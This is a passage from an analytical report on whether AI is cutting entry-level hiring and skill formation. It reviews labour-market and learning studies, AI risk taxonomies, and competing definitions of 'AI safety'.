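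Much of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what they measured. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. The Danish study's main results concern the pay and hours of people in work, which a firm can leave unchanged while hiring no trainees.

Unemployment is also the wrong measure of a skill pipeline. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but found work in a warehouse counts as employed, yet finance will still have one fewer experienced analyst in ten years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of young American graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. This is good news for their job prospects, but it cannot show whether each profession is hiring enough beginners.

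Jobs may also disappear in one place before they appear in another. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites two studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI helps most with founding a business. Payrolls at newly opened workplaces do not yet rise with exposure to AI, though hiring may follow later. The main ADP sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so that sample will overstate the loss if start-ups eventually train the missing juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients. They also cite research suggesting that start-ups built around AI employ relatively senior people.

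The findings still partly conflict. If AI had sharply reduced graduates' job prospects across the American economy, some sign of it should have appeared by the summer of 2026 in comparisons with young people without degrees. The monthly survey is too small to detect a modest effect. The simplest reading is that the loss is real in some white-collar occupations and small or absent elsewhere.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

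The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make firms hire less. To test whether this explained the weaker employment growth among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an existing estimate of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for interest rates. The gap kept widening after rates peaked.

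This evidence does not fully rule out interest rates as a cause. The estimates of sensitivity to interest rates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss what happened to technology firms in 2022. Tucker calculates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, but not for the abrupt initial drop in hiring.

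Another explanation is that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Among young workers, exposed occupations did gain about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and a correction should have ended there, but the most exposed fifth fell roughly another 17 points over the next three and a half years. Over-hiring can therefore explain why the decline began before ChatGPT, which critics rightly emphasise, but it does less to explain why the decline continued.

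Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Juniors learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so training them costs more when everyone works from home. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that remote work explains falling entry-level employment better than AI does. They used job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do (the correlation in their data is 0.7). In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They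 conclude that the disagreement probably comes from the data. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that remote work was also linked to graduate unemployment in 2026.

Adjusting for education shrinks the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education is right if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt educated young people. But AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, and nobody has yet found a way to tell whether it does.

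A general slowdown in hiring could also produce some of the pattern. When firms hire and fire little, people looking for their first job struggle to find one, while those already employed tend to keep theirs. EPI regards low hiring as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. It also argues that AI is probably not driving the weakness, because unemployment has risen for young people without degrees too. The ADP data weaken that argument, since they show youth employment falling in AI-exposed jobs that rarely require a degree, such as clerical work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness in European youth employment to an economic slowdown and a long-standing mismatch of skills.

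The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from which jobs were lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but showed no consistent fall where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The Bank of Korea found a similar difference between industries. Higher interest rates or the after-effects of the pandemic would not obviously produce that pattern. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. In their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they reported that once they allowed for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that earlier losses probably had other causes as well. After they improved their data that summer, estimates of this kind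 became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. AI is probably responsible for part of the fall in junior hiring, and its share is probably growing, but any precise percentage would be a guess.

### Who has lost access to first jobs

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that, at firms that adopted AI, the losses were largest among juniors from universities of middling prestige and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Prestige is only a rough guide to family background, so this finding is weak evidence on whether children of poorer parents are losing more.

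In Korea, people with four-year degrees used to have about the same unemployment rate as young people with less education, but their rate is now 7.0%, compared with 5.4% for the less educated group. The Korean parliament's budget office found that, among occupations exposed to AI, firms hired fewer young people for routine clerical work but more for highly skilled professional jobs, according to Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). Whether a degree helps or hurts may therefore depend on which kind of job it leads to.

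Experience seems to protect less educated workers in exposed jobs less than it protects graduates. In American occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the ADP data show exposed jobs falling behind for people up to the age of 30, not only for those under 26.

Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and in the ADP sample young women's employment has fallen more steeply on average than young men's. The sample over-represents exposed jobs, especially among women, so the national difference is probably smaller. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the American West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

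Beginners also compete with experienced workers for entry-level jobs, so an advertised junior post may not go to a beginner. *The Capability Transfer* cites May 2026 figures from the job site Indeed in which 30% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least ten years' experience and about a quarter from people with less than three.

Evidence from poorer countries is thin. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who find clients through online platforms. They thought AI was mainly replacing beginners and the basic tasks many of them had started with. Most were young students recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the interviews show how they see the problem, not how common it is. A better test would track the share of a platform's jobs that goes to new accounts.

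The Bank of Korea estimated that delayed entry into work lowers lifetime earnings by about 13%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. The estimate concerns the general shift towards hiring experienced workers, whatever its cause.

### What people learn when AI does the work

People who do get a junior job may still learn less in it. In the largest classroom experiment on this question, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey as they did mathematics exercises. One group used a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version with instructions from teachers that gave hints without giving away the answer. A third had only their books and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

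During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Large gains during practice can therefore hide a loss of learning. The tutoring version's careful design prevented this loss, but students who used it did only about as well as those without AI. The students were teenagers who had a few sessions with a 2023 model, which is very different from several years of paid work.

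Shen and Tamkin (2026) used tasks closer to real work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that none of them knew, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

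Scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who let it write everything scored poorly, and those who repeatedly relied on it to fix their errors scored lowest. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had produced, did about as well as people who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so more able or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment was also small and tested people the same day, so it does not show whether a trainee who did badly on the quiz would catch up the next time she used the library or fall further behind with every project.

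Other studies have found that AI helps novices learn. The best evidence from a workplace comes from about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that productivity rose much more among novices than among experienced agents, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents did. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who ran the study, also found that when the system broke down, agents who had worked with it still handled problems faster than they had before they got it. They had therefore learned some of the skill themselves, and the AI was not simply doing the work for them. However, support agents learn most of their job in months, and these agents still decided what to send.

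*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided pupils who used a chatbot to practise English. The pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a comparison group, which is a large gain for so short a programme. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the additional teaching.

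These results conflict less than they seem to, because learners did badly when they could get a finished answer and move on, and better when the tool or a teacher made them do some of the thinking. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how either way of using AI affects a person over a whole apprenticeship.

### Skills that experienced doctors already had

The central evidence of skill loss in people who have finished training is still the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that adenoma detection fell by six percentage points. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 procedures. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

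The centres had begun to use AI for some patients, so the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records do not capture. The doctors may also have been busier. Three months is very little time for a skill built over thousands of procedures to decay, so the doctors may instead have got used to relying on the AI and paid less attention without it. That would still be bad for patients, but it might be quicker to correct than a loss of skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to long periods with or without AI, and then tested everyone without it, could separate these explanations.

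Some studies run longer, but length alone does not enable a study to detect skill loss. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the final set of problems, accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, but this reflects the difficulty of the problems and is not evidence of skill loss. With between 21 and 36 participants each time and no group without AI, the study could not have detected deskilling.

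### Nobody has yet counted the missing experts

No study has followed juniors long enough to show that AI has left a profession short of experts, and none could have by now. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT appeared is now 26 and, in many professions, still a junior.

The longest-running hiring data give at most an early hint of a broken skill pipeline. Among Americans aged 26 to 30, employment growth is 5 to 7 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The estimate depends on which sample of firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, and only the larger one is statistically significant. Many of these people were in the youngest age group when a gap opened there. The shortfall may be following them as they age, or firms may also be hiring fewer people in their late twenties. If the gap keeps spreading to older groups and does not close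 as people enter these occupations later, that will be much stronger evidence of a broken pipeline than another year of low graduate hiring.

To show a shortage, researchers would have to follow people from their first job until they can work unsupervised, both in occupations where AI took over junior work and in similar ones where it did not. They would also need to know how many experts each occupation still requires, since AI may reduce that number. Warning signs would include senior posts that stay empty for longer, rapidly rising pay for experienced staff, or newly qualified people who make more mistakes than earlier cohorts did at the same stage. In a profession that takes ten years to train someone, the juniors whom firms did not hire in 2023 would have qualified in 2033, so their absence would not reduce the number of qualified staff until then.

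## Where AI risk taxonomies place the harm

Nobody will be able to count the missing experts before the 2030s. Until then, people planning for AI harms rely partly on lists of what could go wrong, and they can easily overlook a harm that has no clear place on those lists.

A risk taxonomy is a system for classifying such harms. Companies use taxonomies when they test a product before launch or audit it afterwards, and regulators can use them to define vague words like "harm". A shared vocabulary is useful because people who write about AI risk often use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak personal data from its training or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. Loss of skill, by contrast, has several names,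 including "cognitive enfeeblement" and "capability erosion".

A taxonomy can sort harms by cause, type of damage, who suffers it, or whether it arises before or after the system's release. The case of the law firm that stopped hiring trainees is easy to place only by stage, since the harm arises after release. The immediate cause is the partners' decision, but the harm also depends on rival firms deciding the same thing. Graduates miss out on jobs first, and clients face a shortage of lawyers perhaps ten years later, so the case doesn't fit a single type of damage or a single group of victims.

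### Sorting by who caused it

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. Its method comes from safety engineers, who start from a failure they want to avoid and branch out until they have covered every way it could happen.

The taxonomy first separates harms by whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility". The taxonomy's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Otherwise, the type depends on what the group expected. If the creators expected no major impact on society, the harm is "bigger than expected". If they expected a major impact but no substantial risk, it is "worse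 than expected". If they foresaw harm without intending it, they showed "willful indifference". The two remaining types cover deliberate harm by criminals and by states.

The law firm's case could fit three of these six types. If a single vendor sold the software to every firm and expected no harm, the shortage of lawyers is "worse than expected". If the vendor's managers foresaw the end of traineeships and sold it anyway, they were willfully indifferent. If dozens of vendors supplied hundreds of firms, responsibility is diffuse. The last type fits best, because the shortage depends on what the whole profession does. But most of the questions concern the people who create AI, and the firms that stopped hiring trainees only bought it.

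How a harm is classified affects the remedy. If it was worse than the vendor expected, the vendor probably should have studied its product's effects more carefully. For diffuse harms, Critch and Russell call for new norms that steer all the actors together, backed by regulators with foresight. They compare such harms to traces of lead in food, which no one notices in a single meal but damage mental health as they build up. A traineeship that one firm leaves unfilled is similarly hard to notice. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Theirs points to the profession as a whole instead of the software, but it offers no guidance on training.

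Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded as many as they could by entity, intent and timing. The entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. A third category, "other", covers interactions between the two and unclear cases. Under these definitions, the law firm's case is a human-caused risk that arises after deployment.

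Intent is harder to code. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. A shortage of lawyers is therefore unintentional if the partners never thought about it, but intentional if they saw it coming and cut the intake anyway to save money. In the second case, it gets the same code for intent as a terrorist's use of AI to build a weapon, although the partners may have regretted the shortage. The codes also cannot show that a harm arises only because many firms make the same decision. A single firm that cuts its intake would get the same three codes as an entire profession that does so.

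### Sorting by the kind of damage

Most taxonomies group harms by the kind of damage, and they have long put effects on jobs and reliance on AI in separate categories. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential example, appeared a year before ChatGPT. It illustrates many of the risks with an invented exchange between a user and a model, such as a request to impersonate a relative and obtain someone's bank details. It gives no such examples for economic and environmental harms, because a question and an answer cannot express them well. At the law firm, for instance, each answer the software gives about a contract may be correct, so no single exchange would show the harm.

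Weidinger and colleagues listed effects on employment as an "anticipated" risk that needed further analysis, and harmful stereotypes in chatbots as an "observed" one. In discussing inequality and job quality, they briefly described something close to missed skill formation. Employees might end up in narrow roles, such as checking an AI system's output for errors, with little chance to develop skills or earn more, and those roles might later be automated too. Weidinger and colleagues put overreliance on AI under human–computer interaction, where they worried mainly that people would trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human.

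Slattery and colleagues based their own list of risks on a 2022 version of this taxonomy, which still described effects on job quality as anticipated. Their list has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The loss of traineeships belongs in subdomain 6.2, "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which includes the automation of jobs. The loss of skill belongs in 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people who delegate so much to AI that they become "cognitively enfeebled".

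Two other subdomains seem relevant but fit less well. Subdomain 6.3 covers the devaluation of human effort, including disruption to knowledge-based industries, but its fuller description is mostly about writers and artists whose work AI imitates. Subdomain 6.4, "competitive dynamics", covers only competition among AI developers or states, while part of the problem here is competition between law firms.

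The domains may overlap, so a coder could enter the law firm's case under both 5.2 and 6.2. The two entries wouldn't record that the lost jobs caused the lack of skill. The fuller description of 5.2 comes close because it mentions both the decline of critical thinking and widespread job displacement, but there displacement contributes to a public sense of helplessness, not to a shortage of skilled people. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture interactions between risks, or how likely or severe each risk is.

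It is also doubtful that a graduate whom no firm hires belongs under domain 5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes that domain as covering problematic relationships between humans and AI systems, but the graduate may never have used the software that replaced her. Only domain 7 has "safety" in its title, and it covers AI systems that fail, pursue the wrong goals or have dangerous capabilities. In this scheme, the law firm's problem is an AI risk but not a failure of AI system safety.

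People who write taxonomies do consider employment. Slattery and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental harms in more than three quarters of the frameworks, and they hope future authors will spend less effort listing them again. But the taxonomies don't connect employment to the supply of expertise.

A taxonomy that lists risks and their sources separately could show that connection. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and listed 13 categories of systemic risk and, separately, 50 sources that cause or contribute to them. They adopted the European Union's definition of systemic risk. The law firm's case fits their "economy" category, which includes large effects on the labour market. It might also count as "irreversible change" if the profession could never rebuild its training, though that category is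 mainly about social structures, cultural norms and human relationships. The relevant sources include AI's ability to automate jobs, and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust AI output without checking it enough.

Uuk and colleagues did not link particular sources to particular risks, so their lists do not show how automating junior work could lead to a shortage of experts. They present the taxonomy as a first version, based on a rapid review, and do not judge how plausible any of the risks is. But their general description of systemic risk fits the law firm well. They write that such risks seldom have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event. They also list the difficulty of perceiving and measuring harm as a source of risk.

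### Invented scenarios about AI at work

Slow harms are especially hard to find in records of past incidents, because those records contain only what someone noticed and reported. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to generate hypothetical harms from descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks in an American government database of occupations. For each task, the model produced up to five scenarios in which an AI agent (a system that can pursue a goal with some independence) caused harm. The researchers sorted the resulting 8,356 scenarios into a taxonomy of 15 categories, which they also based on 233 documented incidents and failures.

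Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking what the agent does, made up 21.3% of the generated scenarios. It was second to erroneous actions by agents, which made up 30.6%. Employment displacement made up only 1%.

One model generated these scenarios, and the percentages show how often it produced each kind when prompted in a particular way. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as estimates of how often the harms occur. They asked 45 workers to rate some of the scenarios from their own occupations, and the average plausibility score was about 4 out of 5, though plausible events may still be rare.

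The method also affects which harms appear. A model that analyses one task at a time is unlikely to identify a shortage of people in a profession ten years from now. La Malfa and colleagues give this as the reason societal harms made up only 0.4% of the scenarios, and it probably reduced the share involving employment displacement too.

In most of the scenarios, loss of skill appears as a mild problem for people who work with AI, and loss of work as a severe problem for people whom AI replaces. The model labelled each scenario as augmentation, where the agent helps a worker, or automation, where it does the task alone. It labelled 97% of the capability erosion scenarios as augmentation and 99% of the employment displacement scenarios as automation. It rated severity as "limited" in 79% of the erosion scenarios and as "high" or "critical" in 93% of the displacement scenarios.

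The law firm's missing trainees fit neither category. They never started the job, so they had no skills to erode and no position to be displaced from. The later shortage of lawyers would harm clients and the courts, but La Malfa and colleagues list both erosion and displacement under risks to humans, separate from risks to organisations and to society.

This affects their advice because they recommend governing automation and augmentation separately. They suggest fail-safes, audit trails and plans for handling incidents for automation. For augmentation, they suggest regular skill assessments and work that leaves people real control. A law firm that automates document review would apply the automation measures. Its software might be very well supervised, but because no junior works alongside it, nobody would have a reason to ask how the firm's next lawyers will learn.

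### The International AI Safety Report

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The part on systemic risks has one section on labour market impacts and another on risks to human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left such broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. They kept labour market effects when they deliberately made this AI safety report more selective, though that does not show how much priority those effects should get.

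Bengio and colleagues discuss junior employment under labour market impacts, where they report falling employment among early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI. The section is mostly about how many jobs there will be, what they will pay and who will gain. They come closest to discussing the skill pipeline when they note, as Autor and Thompson do, that automating a job's novice tasks leaves fewer people in it. They do not add that people who cannot enter the occupation now will not be its experts later.

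Skill loss comes under human autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a capacity for self-rule, meaning the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. People need some competence to do this, so the section covers the colonoscopy study and research on critical thinking. It also covers companion chatbots, emotional dependence and mental health. Bengio and colleagues mention that delegating mental work to AI might affect how people develop skills as well as how they maintain them, but their discussion of early learning is about children in education, not beginners at work. The whole section concerns people who use AI or get their information from it, but a graduate can miss out on training without doing either.

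Neither section connects falling junior employment to a later lack of expertise. The closest is a remark in the labour market section that researchers have done less work on what new jobs AI is creating or "how career paths may change as a result of AI". The law firm's problem is an example of such a change, but the remark is half a sentence long and does not mention skill.

The autonomy section describes a possible harm that begins with people's judgement declining, not with firms that stop training beginners, so the labour market evidence in the previous section does not bear on it. Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers argue weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that damage to individuals could eventually spread through institutions. They call these possibilities highly speculative.

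The remedies divide in the same way. For workers who lose their jobs, Bengio and colleagues discuss retraining, for which the evidence is mixed. For people who rely too heavily on AI, they mention training in how to use it well and "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff depend on it too much. Neither kind of remedy helps the trainees the law firm never hired, because retraining is for people who already had a job and drills can only test people who still have one.

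The gap is partly excusable because Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence published before December 2025, when the best data on junior hiring were only months old. But economists had already begun to model the link between junior work and later expertise (Ide 2025; Garicano and Rayo 2025). A sentence connecting the two sections would have been speculative, but no more so than the passage on oversight.

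### What gets lost between two entries

The taxonomies that sort by kind of damage, or partly by who suffers it, divide the law firm's problem in similar places.

| Taxonomy | Fewer junior jobs | Lost or unformed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Automation, access and environmental harms | No direct entry; overreliance is under human–computer interaction |
| Slattery and colleagues | 6.2, inequality and employment quality | 5.2, human agency and autonomy |
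| Uuk and colleagues | Economy | No direct entry; automation bias is a source of risk |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Employment displacement | Capability erosion |
| Bengio and colleagues | Labour market impacts | Risks to human autonomy |

Assessing the law firm's effects on jobs and skills separately understates the harm. Someone who looks only at jobs will find that thirty graduates a year have to look elsewhere, and most will probably find other work, perhaps at lower pay. Someone who looks only at skills will find that the partners can still read a contract. Even added together, these effects amount to a modest harm and leave out the shortage of experienced lawyers.

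Putting the harm in a joint entry instead of splitting it would make it look more serious but also less certain, because a shortage of experts depends on three conditions. Firms must hire fewer trainees, the people they turn away must fail to learn the work elsewhere, and the profession must still need human experts when those people would have qualified. If, for illustration, the first condition has a probability of 60%, and each of the others has a probability of 50% when the earlier ones hold, the shortage has a probability of 15%. Labour economists can study the first condition and researchers on learning can study the second, while the third depends on how good AI becomes at senior work.

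The omission can carry over into practice, because Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies use their 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design. The vendor of the contract software could note under 6.2 that some junior jobs will go, and under 5.2 that lawyers remain in charge of every decision. It could give both answers honestly without anyone considering where the next generation of lawyers will train. People may also not use such fine distinctions. When La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify workplace risks with the seven MIT domains, 52% of the answers went to one domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations.

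A taxonomy can't reasonably be expected to have a separate category for every way one harm can lead to another, because twenty-four subdomains make 276 possible pairs, not counting longer chains. Jobs and skills are also worth studying separately, since payroll records can show a fall in hiring but not whether a trainee understands a contract.

It would be more practical to keep the categories and draw the links between them for harms that seem important. The engineers' method that Critch and Russell borrowed could do this. For example, the failure to avoid could be a shortage of experienced lawyers in ten years. Separate branches would cover firms hiring fewer trainees, trainees learning less from their work, experienced lawyers leaving early, and demand for them growing. Junior employment and skill formation would then be parts of the same problem, and each could have its own warning signs.

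## The dispute over what "safety" should cover

A taxonomy can list lost traineeships as an AI risk without settling whether they are a safety issue. Some researchers want "safety" to cover every harm from AI, and others want it to cover only catastrophes. They often argue about different things, because "AI safety" can mean a field of research, a property of a product or the job of a government agency. An argument about one of these may not hold for the others.

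### Three definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety as a field of research. Their own, the broad definition, covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The catastrophic definition covers only work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The engineering definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that developed around aircraft and nuclear power, so a project belongs if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

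They think many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but use a narrower one in their work. Even the Wikipedia article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

The broad definition covers work on the law firm's problem, but only if the work aims to reduce harm. An economist's study of graduate hiring, done out of curiosity, would not count even if its results were more useful than those of work that did. The catastrophic definition excludes the problem because the firm's software already exists and a shortage of lawyers is not a catastrophe, though it could include the problem if someone showed that the shortage would help cause a catastrophe later.

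The engineering definition gives the oddest result because it classifies work by method. An engineer who diagrammed all the failures that could lead to a shortage of lawyers would be doing AI safety, but economists who modelled the same shortage with wage equations, or used payroll records to count missing junior lawyers, would not.

### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains why the projects everyone already counts as AI safety belong together, and whether using it would help reduce the harm AI does.

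On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition that includes research on bomb-making instructions but excludes research on hate speech hides this common cause. The engineering definition would exclude work that nearly everyone counts as safety research, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Any definition broader than harm prevention would include projects with nothing in common.

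This part of the argument is weaker for the law firm than for hate speech. The loss of trainees results from hourly billing and the risk that trained staff will leave, so it shares no technical cause with the bomb instructions. The only connection is that AI contributes to both. By that standard, a field for the harms of electricity would have to cover both electrocution and the unemployment of lamplighters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a common aim is enough, as it is in medicine, where surgeons and epidemiologists share few methods.

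For the second standard, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The broad community ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent it. The other two rank projects the same way, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. These two communities must therefore rank some useful projects and knowledgeable people last, whatever their merit, and will probably prevent less harm.

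Under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that added a claim about future systems would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, because the people who add such claims are mostly those who already accept the definition. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

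In an AI safety community that covered a broad range of harms, work on catastrophes would get priority only on its merits, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it would not come first.

### Whether a broad field would rank by merit

The comparison between the three communities is close to true by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by merit, then find that it does better than communities that rank only partly by merit. They give no evidence that a real field would rank projects this way if it covered every harm. Its members might favour what they were trained to do, or whatever was in the news. A fair test would assume that both broad and narrow fields rank projects imperfectly.

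The merit of a project is also hard to judge in advance. Suppose a funder can support one more project and has three applications. One team wants to test a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, and will have results in six months. Another wants to find out whether a wage subsidy keeps law firms training people, and will need ten years to see how many experienced lawyers it produces. A third wants to prevent a future system from escaping human control, and may never be able to test its method before it is needed. Either of the last two could prevent far more harm than the filter, but the filter has the best evidence when the funder decides. Opening the field to every harm could therefore disadvantage work on both slow and catastrophic harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves argue that being easier to assess counts in favour of work on existing systems.

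They also say little about what happens to projects excluded from AI safety. Garicano, Rayo and Ide all worked out how automation could end training without anyone calling them safety researchers. If another field does the work and governments listen, a narrow definition does little harm. The broad definition helps most with harms that no other field has taken on. The law firm's problem is partly one of these, because research on jobs is mostly separate from research on skills. That is a reason to study the whole chain, but labour economists could do it as well as AI safety researchers, perhaps better.

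### When a changed career is a harm

In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that safety research assumes that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful and that, with enough information, one could measure whether it occurs when someone deploys a system. Normative work that challenges these assumptions is often outside the field.

A changed career path is not harmful in itself. A graduate who would have become a lawyer but instead runs a company's contract software may earn as much and enjoy the work more. Calling her worse off means comparing her life with a career that never happened. A later lack of experienced lawyers is more plausibly a harm, but only if the profession still needs them.

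Measurement is less of an obstacle. A shortage of experts would not show up in a study of a single firm's use of the software, but a researcher who followed the whole profession for long enough could measure it. The shortage therefore passes the test of being measurable with enough information.

Stricter tests would exclude the law firm's case. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, requires that a harm be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. At the law firm, the link is hardly direct because it runs through the partners' decision to stop hiring. Another CSET report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, could include the case more easily. It lists "integration harm" as a form of unintentional harm separate from AI failures, and warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect it.

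Safety engineers need to trace harm to its causes so that they can prevent it and hold people responsible. Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that AI's opacity and its complex interaction with its surroundings make this hard. Tracing the cause of a single lost traineeship may be impossible, because a rejected graduate cannot know whether she lost the job to software, high interest rates or a better candidate.

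Under the broad definition and the footnote, an economist who assumed that lost traineeships were harmful and looked for a remedy would be doing AI safety, but a philosopher who asked whether society owes graduates the careers they hoped for might not be. This is awkward because much of the disagreement about this harm depends on questions like the philosopher's.

### How the word has stretched

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "safety" has grown, and take no side on whether it should have. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of words to do with harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later came to include milder acts, such as a single unintended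 slight, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to different kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague at work, which he calls horizontal creep.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the term "safety" has crept beyond its meaning in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and the acceptable level varies between industries. International standards for electronic systems and for cars are based on this idea. By this definition, the law firm's software is safe because it doesn't injure anyone or destroy anything.

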